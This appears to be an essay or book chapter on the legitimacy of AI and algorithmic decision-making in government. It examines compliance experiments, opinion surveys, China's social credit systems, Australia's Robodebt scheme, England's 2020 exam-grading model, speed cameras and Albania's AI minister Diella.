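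People sometimes comply with machines that they think are wrong. *Computer says no*, a doctoral thesis on the authority of digital technology (Weggemans, 2025), describes a group of tourists who cycled into an Amsterdam road tunnel because they were following their navigation app. One of them had seen the red signs and remembered thinking that bicycles were not allowed in, but afterwards he blamed Apple. Weggemans argues that trust cannot fully explain such cases, because people sometimes feel unable to ignore a computer even when they don't believe it. But a cyclist who feels this way about his phone does not think he owes it obedience.

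The orders were also very different from a decision to stop a benefit. Participants in the shock experiments obeyed an order to do something to somebody else and lost only peace of mind themselves, while the family has to accept a loss. A soldier might fire when his officer tells him to but refuse to pay the officer a fine, and a person who would never hurt a stranger on a machine's orders might willingly pay a parking ticket it issued. Research ethics require that participants be free to leave, but the family can't leave, so its compliance may owe more to force than theirs did.

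Refusal is just as hard to interpret. The two people who defied the robot at the eighth button may have thought it was entitled to run the session, but not to have someone hurt. Similarly, a taxpayer can accept a government's right to tax and still refuse to pay for a war.

People may be less willing to accept a machine's opinion when it can punish them for rejecting it. In an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat (2021), a robot tried to change people's answers in tests of attention and memory. It had more success when it acted as an equal than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. This is some of the evidence closest to the benefit case, because the robot could cost people money, though it was trying to persuade them rather than judge them.

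### Paying a machine's fine

An experiment on legitimacy would have to require people to give something up if they obey, and let them disobey without risk. Suppose participants earn $20 by checking receipts for errors. An AI system then reviews their work, decides that some of them broke the rules, and orders each of those people to return $5. Each one puts the money, or nothing, in an envelope and seals it. The researchers can count the money from each group but cannot tell who paid, and participants know this, so they have no reason to pay out of fear of punishment.

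Some people would pay out of honesty or kindness, so one group should get a polite request for $5 with no decision behind it. The researchers would vary four things in the other groups:

- whether a person or an AI system makes the decision
- how often its earlier decisions were wrong
- whether participants can put their case before it decides
- whether the university backs the order, or says that it takes no position on whether anyone pays

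Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 per cent of participants return the money when someone merely asks. If 58 per cent return it when an AI system orders it with the university's backing, but only 43 per cent when the university takes no position, then the university's backing accounts for 15 of the 18 extra points. The system's authority accounts for three at most. If the 43 per cent rose to 55 when participants learned that the system was almost never wrong, its perceived wisdom would also be increasing compliance. Even then, participants might be returning the money because the system had convinced them they owed it, rather than because they accepted its authority.

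To separate these motives, the researchers would also have to ask participants separately whether the system was right about them and whether it had the right to decide. Participants who thought the system had made a mistake in their case would be the most revealing. If they paid anyway and said the decision was the system's to make, they would be treating its order as binding regardless of its content.

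The experiment should also avoid deceiving people, since suspicious participants may behave differently. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, shows that researchers can study obedience without deception, even with electric shocks. Volunteers come in pairs and take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on the experimenter's orders, so nobody needs a cover story. Similarly, a working AI system could review real receipts, with an error rate the researchers had measured beforehand. Some participants would then lose money because of the system's mistakes, as some families do in the benefit case, and the researchers could repay them after collecting the envelopes.

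## What opinion surveys show

Opinion surveys reach far more people than laboratory experiments, and some directly measure support for replacing officials with AI. The share in favour ranges from under 5 per cent to 75 per cent, depending on the job, the country and the wording of the question. Most respondents have never lived under the arrangements they are judging, so a high figure may reflect belief that AI has a right to decide, dislike of politicians, or a generous reading of the question.

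### Seats for an algorithm

The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain, which regularly surveys Europeans about technology. In January 2019, researchers for its *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) asked 2,576 adults in eight countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". They reported that 25 per cent were somewhat or totally in favour. The figures for the eight countries average 29 per cent, so the true share may have been a little higher.

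IE University's press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, compared AI with politicians, but the survey question did not. Respondents could have wanted AI to make some important decisions while politicians kept making the rest.

IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, the United States and China in January 2021. It asked how people would feel about "reducing the number of national parliamentarians in your country" and giving their seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, though only 16 per cent strongly. Support was 75 per cent in China and 40 per cent in the United States.

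IE University announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots. But the question combined three proposals: a smaller parliament, an algorithm in some of the seats, and a promise that the algorithm would serve the respondent's own interests. Someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could say yes. Many Italians wanted fewer politicians. In a referendum four months earlier, about 70 per cent of Italian voters had approved cutting parliament by more than a third.

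Six countries took part in both surveys, and their answers changed by very different amounts:

| Country | 2019: AI makes important decisions | 2021: AI gets some seats in parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Spain | 26% | 66% |

Spain's rise of 40 points is much too large to be sampling error, even with only a few hundred respondents per country. Spaniards may have grown fonder of AI during the pandemic, but it is odd that the British and the Dutch did not. The university also used a different company to recruit respondents in 2021. A likelier explanation is that the second question measured people's opinions of their parliament as well as of AI. Oscar Jonsson, the academic director of the centre that ran the survey, similarly linked the result to a decades-long decline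 in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021).

An algorithm with a few seats among hundreds would also have little power of its own, because the human members could outvote it. People who would welcome it there have not agreed that it may stop anyone's income.

### Chatbots and representatives

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, compares AI with politicians more directly. Since 2025, its Global Dialogues have surveyed about a thousand people at a time in some 70 countries. *How the World Lives with AI*, its summary of the 2025 rounds, reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37 per cent agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives.

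Other accounts of the same research define the 58 per cent differently. In Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), it is the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trust elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* is consistent with this, reporting a 30-point gap. But the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, gives 58 per cent as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives. This is probably a mistake, because the organisation's other reports put that share at 37 or 38 per cent.

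If 58 per cent of people trust their chatbot and 28 per cent trust their representatives, then between 30 and 58 per cent trust the chatbot but not the representatives, depending on how many trust both. The share who think AI would make better decisions is also smaller than the share who trust their chatbot to act in their interests.

Trust in a chatbot's intentions is still notable because it goes beyond trust in its accuracy. But a chatbot helps the person using it and seldom refuses anyone money, whereas the system in the benefit case serves the agency. Participants also distinguished chatbots from their owners, with 55 per cent trusting AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusting AI companies.

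Elected representatives are also easy to outrank because trust in them is low. In the OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026), 37 per cent of people across the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries had high or moderately high trust in their parliament. In the Global Dialogues, chatbots also ranked above civil servants and faith leaders, but below family doctors and public research institutions. People who choose a chatbot over a politician might therefore choose a doctor over both.

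In the 2025 rounds, 28 per cent agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome, according to the Collective Intelligence Project. This comes close to accepting authority based on wisdom alone, and 28 per cent is a sizeable minority for a proposal to set law aside. But the statement did not specify who would benefit from the outcome or who would lose. Respondents might also have imagined very different cases, such as a traffic system ignoring a pointless speed limit or a computer overruling a judge.

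### From job matching to prison

In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about a program that scores prisoners who are up for parole. Its report, *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, found that 42 per cent considered such scoring acceptable and 56 per cent did not. Half thought the program would be fair to the prisoners, so some must have thought it fair and still objected.

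A more recent European survey, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), asked people in ten countries whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of decisions, including parole. For each, respondents could accept a fully automatic system, accept AI only with some human supervision, or oppose it.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
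| Matching job seekers to vacancies | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Eligibility for welfare and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Eligibility for an immigration visa | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Opposition rises as the decisions become more serious for the person concerned. A bad job suggestion wastes a few minutes, while a refusal of parole can keep someone in prison for years. This fits Scharpf's view that governments need stronger justification when their decisions hurt people more. Another possible reason is that people think judging whether a prisoner has changed requires more human understanding than directing traffic does.

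Police use of AI looks like an exception. Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* reports that three-quarters of respondents in the same survey backed AI for the police and armed forces, including facial recognition and biometric surveillance. Support reached 84.7 per cent in Romania. Respondents were less positive about AI in elections, where some 40 per cent expected it to be used mostly in harmful ways. Davies (2024) reported for Euronews that this share was over half in the United Kingdom and Spain.

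The two results are compatible if people see surveillance as a tool for officers and parole scoring as a judgment on a person. When a camera recognises a suspect, the police still decide whether to make an arrest and a court still decides the verdict. Respondents may also expect surveillance to be used on other people rather than on themselves.

In its ninth Global Dialogue, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6 per cent said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Yet 36.6 per cent in the same round thought AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives.

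This is some of the best survey evidence that people distinguish how well a machine judges from whether it has the right to decide. Participants who accepted the premise and still said "never" cannot have been objecting to the number of mistakes. But some may not have accepted it, just as readers of the robot-judge stories doubted the algorithm after learning that it was highly accurate. "Never" also rules out AI sentencing under any conditions, so the answer doesn't show whether these people object to the lack of a hearing or to the machine itself.

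The 1,103 participants came from an online research panel and do not represent the populations of their 69 countries. Two-thirds were under 35. Their opposition to AI sentencing is more striking because a panel this young might be expected to favour AI more than the general public does. In IE University's 2021 survey, Europeans aged 25 to 34 were the most supportive of algorithms in parliament.

Only 3.7 per cent of respondents said they would most like an AI to make their community's decisions on their behalf, and only 8.4 per cent chose a human who would do so. A much larger share, 49.7 per cent, wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Most respondents did not want anyone, human or AI, to decide for them. When the alternative was a long meeting, 33 per cent preferred an AI that quickly gave an answer by applying existing rules.

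Other recent surveys show reluctance about AI in court. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans about chatbots that give legal advice and AI systems that propose settlements in place of a judge. They cite national surveys from Germany and the Netherlands in which people considered legal uses of AI especially risky and few approved of them. In one German survey of 71 tasks, people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society. But risk ratings don't measure whether people would feel bound by an AI's ruling.

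People can also prefer a human to a machine that makes no mistakes. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten countries in October 2025 whether they would rather have a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss. Of the respondents, 90.3 per cent chose the human and 9.7 per cent chose the AI. But a boss also encourages people, covers for them and socialises with them, so this is weaker evidence about an official they never meet.

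### The same benefit, three levels of support

The 2021 and 2024 surveys both asked about welfare, but "support" meant something different in each because the questions differed. In 2021, respondents read that AI often decides more accurately than humans, then chose whether a human or an AI should decide on "approving your social welfare payments". In 2024, respondents could also choose AI with human supervision.

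| Who counts as a supporter | Share of Europeans |
|---|---|
| 2021: people who would rather have an AI than a human decide | 30% |
| 2024: people who accept AI, with or without human supervision | 58.6% |
| 2024: people who accept a fully automatic system | 12.4% |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that most Europeans trust AI to decide who gets welfare or that seven in eight would not let it decide alone. The first two rows do not show that support almost doubled in three years, because the same view could be counted differently in each. Someone who wants software to check incomes and a caseworker to make the decision would probably have chosen the human in 2021 but would have counted as a supporter of AI in 2024. Only the third row describes people who accept something like the benefit system, and even they may have assumed that families could appeal.

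"Supervision" is just as vague. It could mean a caseworker who studies every file or an official who has 72 seconds for each, and the experiments on AI decision-makers suggest that many respondents would be satisfied with the official.

The 2021 question also favoured AI by asking who should approve welfare payments, visas and mortgages, rather than who should stop or refuse them. Respondents were therefore imagining a favourable outcome, and 70 per cent still wanted a human to make the decision.

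### Social credit in China

China's social credit systems offer a test with real penalties. The term covers a range of schemes that record whether people and companies follow the rules. The authorities blacklist people who defy court judgments, for example, and can stop them from buying plane tickets. Some cities have scored residents, and private companies have run voluntary schemes that reward customers with good scores. Officials and courts make many of the decisions, so the systems are far from rule by a wise machine, though much of the recording and sharing of data is automatic.

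*China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019) reports the political scientist Genia Kostka's survey of 2,209 Chinese internet users in early 2018. About 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and only 1 per cent disapproved. Approval was strongest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban respondents. Kostka found that these well-informed people saw the systems as a source of benefits and a way to make business and society more honest, although she had reason to expect them to worry most about privacy.

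So the strongest supporters had relatively little to fear. A prosperous manager in Shanghai is more likely to have a hotel deposit waived than to be blacklisted, and may be glad that the system punishes swindlers. Most respondents had also used a commercial scheme, while few knew they belonged to a government one. Much of the 80 per cent approval may therefore be for a rewards programme, or for penalties that fall on other people.

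In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao tested whether support for social credit depended on what people knew about it. Their experiment involved 750 students in three regions. Students who learned about the system's potential for political repression supported it significantly less than others. Telling students that it helped to maintain social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had already heard this from the government. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more supportive, though they may have trusted the government more to begin with.

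The experiment shows that part of the approval depended on students not knowing how the state could use the system. A poll that never mentions penalties leaves respondents similarly uninformed. Students who learned about repression may have objected to its targets, such as critics of the government, rather than to the lack of a hearing. An experimenter could separate the two objections by telling some participants that the system punishes only proven fraudsters but lets nobody appeal.

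Fear of speaking freely could also inflate approval. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) measured this fear in China with list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it. For example, half of the respondents see three harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have confidence in the government". If the first group agrees with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive one. Robinson and Tannenberg found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

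If the same were true of social credit, real approval in Kostka's survey would be about 55 per cent, which is still a majority. The exaggeration could be smaller, because criticising a credit score is less dangerous than criticising the Communist Party. The students who read about repression may have changed their minds, or they may have taken the information as a sign that they could safely say what they already thought. Fear may also have inflated the share of Chinese respondents who welcomed algorithms in parliament, which was 75 per cent.

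### Decisions without politics

Many people in democracies say they would like to hear less from politicians. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse studied this attitude in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), using a 1998 survey of about 1,300 Americans and a series of focus groups. In the survey, 86 per cent agreed that elected officials should stop talking and take action, and 60 per cent agreed that compromise in politics means selling out one's principles. Nearly a third thought government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions.

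Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most people don't care much about policy and dislike the arguing it involves. They would happily leave decisions to someone else, as long as that person had nothing to gain from the decisions and understood ordinary people's lives. Many people therefore accept experts or business leaders in government more because they think politicians are selfish than because they admire the wisdom of those who would replace them.

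An algorithm looks ideal from this point of view because it takes no bribes and doesn't need to be re-elected. The 2021 question about parliament described a decision-maker devoted to the respondent's interests, but left out that people's interests conflict. An algorithm serving one family might have to disappoint another, and choosing between them would again be a political decision.

But the public that Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe would not accept the benefit system. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse chose the word "stealth" because people want democratic procedures to be out of sight most of the time but available when needed. A citizen who never attends a meeting still wants to know that she could remove a bad official. The family doesn't have to deal with procedures, but it has no way to hold the system accountable when something goes wrong.

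People can also hold the decider's lack of self-interest against it. In the ninth Global Dialogue, at least 45 per cent of every demographic group endorsed an argument that humans should decide because they are affected, unlike the AI, "which is not affected at all". Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's respondents wanted a decider with nothing to gain, while these participants seem to want one who also has something to lose, or at least has to live under the same rules.

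Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) dispute the view that people want to be left out of politics. In *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?*, they found that people who were frustrated with ordinary politics were often especially willing to take part in a discussion with their representative. They argue that such people withdraw because they think politics is corrupt and their participation pointless. Similarly, 48.7 per cent of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants said a main obstacle to having a say was that their view would change nothing. People like this might tell a pollster that an algorithm could do better than parliament, but still prefer a parliament that listened to them.

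### A wary public

The public is cautious about AI when pollsters ask about it in general, without comparing it to politicians. The Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries how they felt about AI's growing use in daily life. In the median country, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six things. The largest group, 35 per cent, had no confidence that the agencies would achieve any of the six.

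| What government use of AI would achieve | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People expect government AI to do more for results than for process, or, in Schmidt's terms, more for output than for throughput. The differences are modest, and only a minority are confident even that AI will improve services. Many people have no settled view. About a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know, and in IE University's 2024 survey 61 per cent were unaware of any use of AI in their government's services.

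This wariness contradicts the enthusiasm for algorithms in parliament less than it seems to. The OECD found that people who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, so distrust of politicians isn't simply a reason to like AI. But the OECD asked about AI used by governments, while the 2021 question offered AI in place of politicians. Someone who thinks politicians are corrupt can sensibly want a machine to replace them and also fear what they would do with one. The benefit system belongs to a government agency, so people's opinion of the agency is likely to carry over to the system.

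Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and criticized researchers for often treating perception, trust and acceptance as interchangeable. The review defines acceptance as willingness to use AI. That definition suits a driver considering a self-driving car, but not a family that loses its income because of an AI system's decision, since the family isn't the one using the system.

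Neither wary nor enthusiastic survey answers show how people would respond to an AI decision against them. People can worry about AI and still feel bound to obey it, and they can be enthusiastic about it before it has refused them anything. The OECD cites a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of people thought that using AI to process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25 per cent thought it was not, and 30 per cent were unsure. Applicants whom the system had just turned down might answer differently.

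An ordinary national poll would include very few people whose payments an AI benefit system had stopped. In a country of 50 million adults where the system stops 100,000 people's payments in a year, a poll of 1,000 would include about two of them. Finding one person who had wrongly lost a payment would take about 50,000 interviews. Pollsters would do better to recruit people when they apply for the benefit, ask whether the system has the right to decide, and ask again after it has decided.

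## Governments that let machines decide

Several governments have already let machines make decisions that took away people's money, university places or clean driving licences. These people experienced real losses, whereas participants in a study may only imagine them. But no experimenter held the procedure fixed while varying the result, and most of the people affected had several grievances at once.

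Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, and England's 2020 school grades used a statistical formula. Neither system was advanced AI or had a reputation for wisdom. These cases can show how people react when a state enforces a computer's results, but not whether people would have been more patient with a system reputed to be wise. Albania's case is closer to that question, because its prime minister credited an AI system with exceptional virtues before it had done any of the work he said it would do.

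### A year's wages divided by 26

Robodebt was the public's name for a scheme that Australia's welfare agency piloted in 2015 and expanded in 2016 to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only yearly totals. The agency's computers compared those totals with the earnings people had reported. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply better figures, the system typically divided the year's earnings by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

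Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of A$550 in each. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and earns A$26,000 by the end of the year. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The system spreads her earnings evenly over the year, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, that income would have entitled her to only A$100 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

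Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves and could require employers to hand over payroll records. The law required the agency to show that a debt existed, but Robodebt left the checking to recipients, who had to find payslips or bank statements that were often several years old. Someone who never answered, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, could end up with a debt based on averages, a 10 per cent fee and calls from a debt collector.

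The government claimed that the scheme would save well over A$1 billion, and ministers insisted that it was working well. Unlike the family in the benefit case, recipients could ask for a review and then go to a tribunal, though it had the power only to correct individual debts, not to make anyone answer for the method. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Rulings at that level were not public, so other recipients seldom learned of them, and the agency kept averaging everyone else's income.

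The government recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people before it gave up the scheme. Some presumably believed the letter, some were afraid, and some could no longer find the payslips that would have cleared them, so their payments are weak evidence that they thought the agency was right. Others published their stories through a campaign called #NotMyDebt.

The scheme continued despite the publicity until lawyers stopped it, and the governing coalition won the 2019 election while it was still running. In November 2019, the agency stopped relying on averages alone after the government's own chief legal adviser had found no proper basis for the method. The Federal Court then declared, with the government's consent, that one woman's debt was invalid. The government promised refunds the following year and later agreed to pay compensation.

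A royal commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and wrote that it had made many people feel like criminals. Lind and Tyler would expect this kind of injury, because people learned something from the letters about their standing as well as their money. The commission also found that government lawyers had warned against averaging before the scheme began.

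Robodebt's bad results are almost impossible to separate from its bad procedure, because the procedure caused them. An official who had asked the woman's employer for her fortnightly pay would have found no debt. Australians had ample grounds to condemn the scheme both for its mistakes, as someone who reasons like Raz could, and for its lack of any acceptable justification, as someone who reasons like Estlund could.

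### Last year's pupils, this year's grades

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject from strongest to weakest. For larger classes, its statistical model used the rankings but not the estimated grades. It took the school's results in that subject, usually from the previous three years, adjusted them for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

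Suppose a school entered 20 students for chemistry, and its adjusted past results implied two A grades and one fail. The two top-ranked students got the As. The third could not get one, however brilliant, and the student ranked last failed even if her teacher was sure she would have passed. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates. Such classes are more common in private schools, where the share of top grades rose more than in state schools.

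Ministers and Ofqual claimed that the model was fair because it kept grades comparable between schools and with earlier years. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, and some schools are more generous than others. But when Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data, it gave only about 60 per cent of students in a typical subject the exact grade they had earned.

The grades came out on 13 August. About 39 per cent were lower than the teacher's estimate and 2 per cent were higher. Students could not appeal themselves, but their school could on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. Nobody could challenge the judgment behind the ranking. The government hastily promised to allow appeals based on mock exam results as well. Ofqual published rules for these appeals two days after the results and withdrew them the same evening.

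Students chanted against the algorithm outside the Department for Education. On 17 August, four days after the results, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade. Scotland had abandoned its own adjusted grades six days earlier.

In 2019 about 25 per cent of A-level grades in England were an A or an A*, the two highest. Under the model, the figure for 2020 was nearly 28 per cent, and the switch to teachers' estimates raised it to about 38 per cent. The switch ended the protests, although it gave students no hearing and the estimates were no more open to appeal than the model's grades. The estimates were probably too generous on the whole, but hardly anyone protested against them.

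Outcome favourability therefore explains much of the reversal, though perhaps not all of it. Teachers had assessed their own students, whereas the model's grades were based partly on the past results of other students at the same school. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told MPs that September that the approach had failed to win public confidence even where it worked exactly as intended. Students who had reasonably expected a grade, he said, would not accept a lower one based on rankings and statistical predictions. Taylor had a motive for saying this, because it blames the policy more than how Ofqual carried it out.

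A survey that August could have tested Taylor's explanation. Every student in the larger classes had gone through the same procedure, but about three in five of the model's grades matched the teacher's. If students whose grades had not been lowered still denied that Ofqual had the right to grade them this way, their own results could not be the reason, though sympathy for friends might be.

### The camera and the constable

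British police have used automatic speed cameras since the early 1990s, and the cameras seldom measure speed incorrectly. Supporters claim the cameras save lives, and an official evaluation in 2005 reported large falls in deaths and serious injuries at camera sites. Some of the fall would have happened anyway, because the authorities tended to put cameras where there had recently been unusually many crashes.

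A driver who gets a penalty notice can pay it or contest it in court. The owner of the car must say who was driving, which can amount to a confession. Two motorists argued that this violated the right to silence, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them in 2007.

About four in five people in British surveys of the period supported speed cameras, yet drivers complained about them bitterly. The criminologist Helen Wells examined these complaints in *The Techno-Fix versus the Fair Cop* (2008), drawing on Tyler's account of procedural justice. Drivers felt that cameras treated them unfairly in a way that a police officer might not. An officer can listen to an explanation, take an empty road into account and let someone off with a warning, whereas a camera records the speed and the driver gets a letter days later.

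These complaints are unusually informative because a driver can make them while admitting to speeding. They are about how the driver was treated, so a more accurate camera would not resolve them. But a driver who has just been fined has a strong motive to find fault with the process. Some who would have preferred an officer may have hoped to talk their way out of the fine, which fits Zarsky's suspicion that people like human officials they expect to favour them.

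The broad support came mostly from people who weren't facing a penalty, as much of the support for China's social credit systems probably did. The penalty was also modest, at £60 and three points on the licence, although a driver who collected 12 points could lose the licence. The camera only takes the measurement, while Parliament set the penalty, the police send the notice, and a court will hear anyone who disputes it. A driver who thinks the penalty is rightful may be deferring to these institutions and trusting the camera only to give a correct reading.

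People may turn against a machine when they lose faith in the authority behind it. During France's yellow vest protests of 2018 and 2019, which began over fuel taxes, protesters covered, damaged or destroyed about 60 per cent of the country's speed cameras, according to the interior minister. The cameras measured speed as well as before, but many protesters saw them as another way for the government to take money from people who had to drive.

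### A minister without cousins

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that was to include an AI system named Diella. The newspaper Dawn reported that Rama promised Diella would decide all public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Until then, Diella had been an assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services.

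Rama chose procurement, the area in which Albanians had most reason to distrust human decision-makers. In the commentary *Albania's AI minister*, the political scientist Tika calls it the country's most corruption-prone domain and notes that contract scandals had plagued Rama's own governments. Pillay (2025), in *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government*, quotes Rama's argument that the system never sleeps, needs no pay, has no personal interests and "has no cousins", who he said are a big issue in Albania.

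Rama praised the program's integrity more than its skill, and his only evidence of that integrity was that a program has no relatives. The Americans Hibbing and Theiss-Morse studied also wanted a decision-maker with nothing to gain.

On 18 September Rama used part of his speaking time in parliament to show a video of the avatar, a woman in traditional dress. Semini (2025), in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, describes a three-minute speech. The avatar said that it had no personal ambition and that the constitution speaks of duties, accountability and transparency, not "of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". It also told the deputies that it was constitutional, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Whoever wrote the speech evidently thought a minister needed legal standing as well as incorruptibility.

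Opposition deputies banged on their desks until the speaker ended the session after 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote on the government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Gazmend Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's deputies, called the appointment unconstitutional and wrote of "the Prime Minister's buffoonery" (ProPakistani, *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI “Minister” to Fight Corruption*, 2025). According to Semini, the opposition believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption but did not explain how.

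The protest is weak evidence that people reject machine authority. DW notes that the same deputies disputed the election that returned Rama to power, so they would probably have disrupted any minister's debut. The 82 votes are equally weak evidence that people accept it, because they were for a whole programme and came from a majority that would have backed Rama anyway. The communications professor Artan Fuga told DW that the avatar distracted the opposition, which argued about a cartoon figure instead of the government's legitimacy.

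Lawyers raised a nonpartisan objection. DW explains that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person. Sokol Hazizaj, one of the lawyers, argued that a minister has to answer to citizens and that an algorithm can't. The president seemed to recognise the difficulty, because the decree did not list Diella among the ministers and instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister".

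### From all decisions to none

The government planned a much narrower role for Diella than it had announced. Pillay reported in October 2025 that officials intended to use it at four stages of a tender: drafting the terms, setting the criteria for bidders, fixing a maximum price and checking that documents were valid. A human expert would approve its recommendation at each stage. AKSHI, the state's information agency, had built Diella with Microsoft by further training one of OpenAI's GPT models.

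None of this had started. An information technology specialist told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot" that still gave visitors to e-Albania simple answers. In September 2026, a year after the announcement, Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj described AI in procurement as an aim for autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

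Diella therefore had no record of judging tenders, good or bad. Rama gave it its title before it had proved itself, whereas Weber's charismatic leaders had to keep proving their gift. According to Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a *New York Times* report, analysts at the German Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless concluded that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. If that is what they wrote, they were crediting the system for decisions in which it had no known part.

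Its actual record was in more routine work. By October 2025 it had handled almost a million interactions with citizens and issued over 36,000 official documents. Tika, a severe critic of the appointment, accepts that e-Albania has reduced petty corruption, because people who apply online do not meet an official who might want a bribe. Albanians who had experienced this had good reason to think that machines could make other services less corrupt too. But awarding a tender disappoints every bidder except the winner, whereas issuing a birth certificate online gives people what they asked for.

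The government said little about what a disappointed bidder could do. Officials promised that every step would be logged and open to audit, but Pillay found that they had not explained how citizens could review the system's reasons. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), a human rights group and a research centre in Tirana, found that Albania's existing instruments offered technical guidance on AI but no clear legal duties and no mechanisms for oversight or accountability.

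Tika argues that this vagueness suits politicians. If a company complains about a tender, the algorithm appears to have made the choice, and parliament cannot impeach it. Battista and Rivas-de-Roca (2025), in *Experimenting with algorithmic governance*, add that AI can reproduce the biases of the people who shaped it, and that the public may accept those biases because it believes machines are impartial. Both arguments depend on people believing Rama's claim, but neither work measures how many do.

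Even if Diella had worked, it would have been a mild test of whether people accept coercion by an AI, because a company that loses a tender can bid for the next one.

### The agency behind the avatar

In December 2025 prosecutors placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by a network of investigative journalists, reports that prosecutors suspect officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 prosecutors had brought charges against the two officials and two owners of technology companies, though nobody had been indicted, and courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

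The accusations concern people, and a program can work fairly even if its makers are dishonest, but its makers can also change it. Alfapress' *New York Times*, another summary of the American report, mentions the worry that someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or feed it inaccurate data. Rama's argument that Diella has no cousins does not address this worry, because the people who maintain Diella have cousins. AKSHI is also under the prime minister's authority, as the Tirana Times points out, so he ultimately controls Diella, which was supposed to remove the need to trust him.

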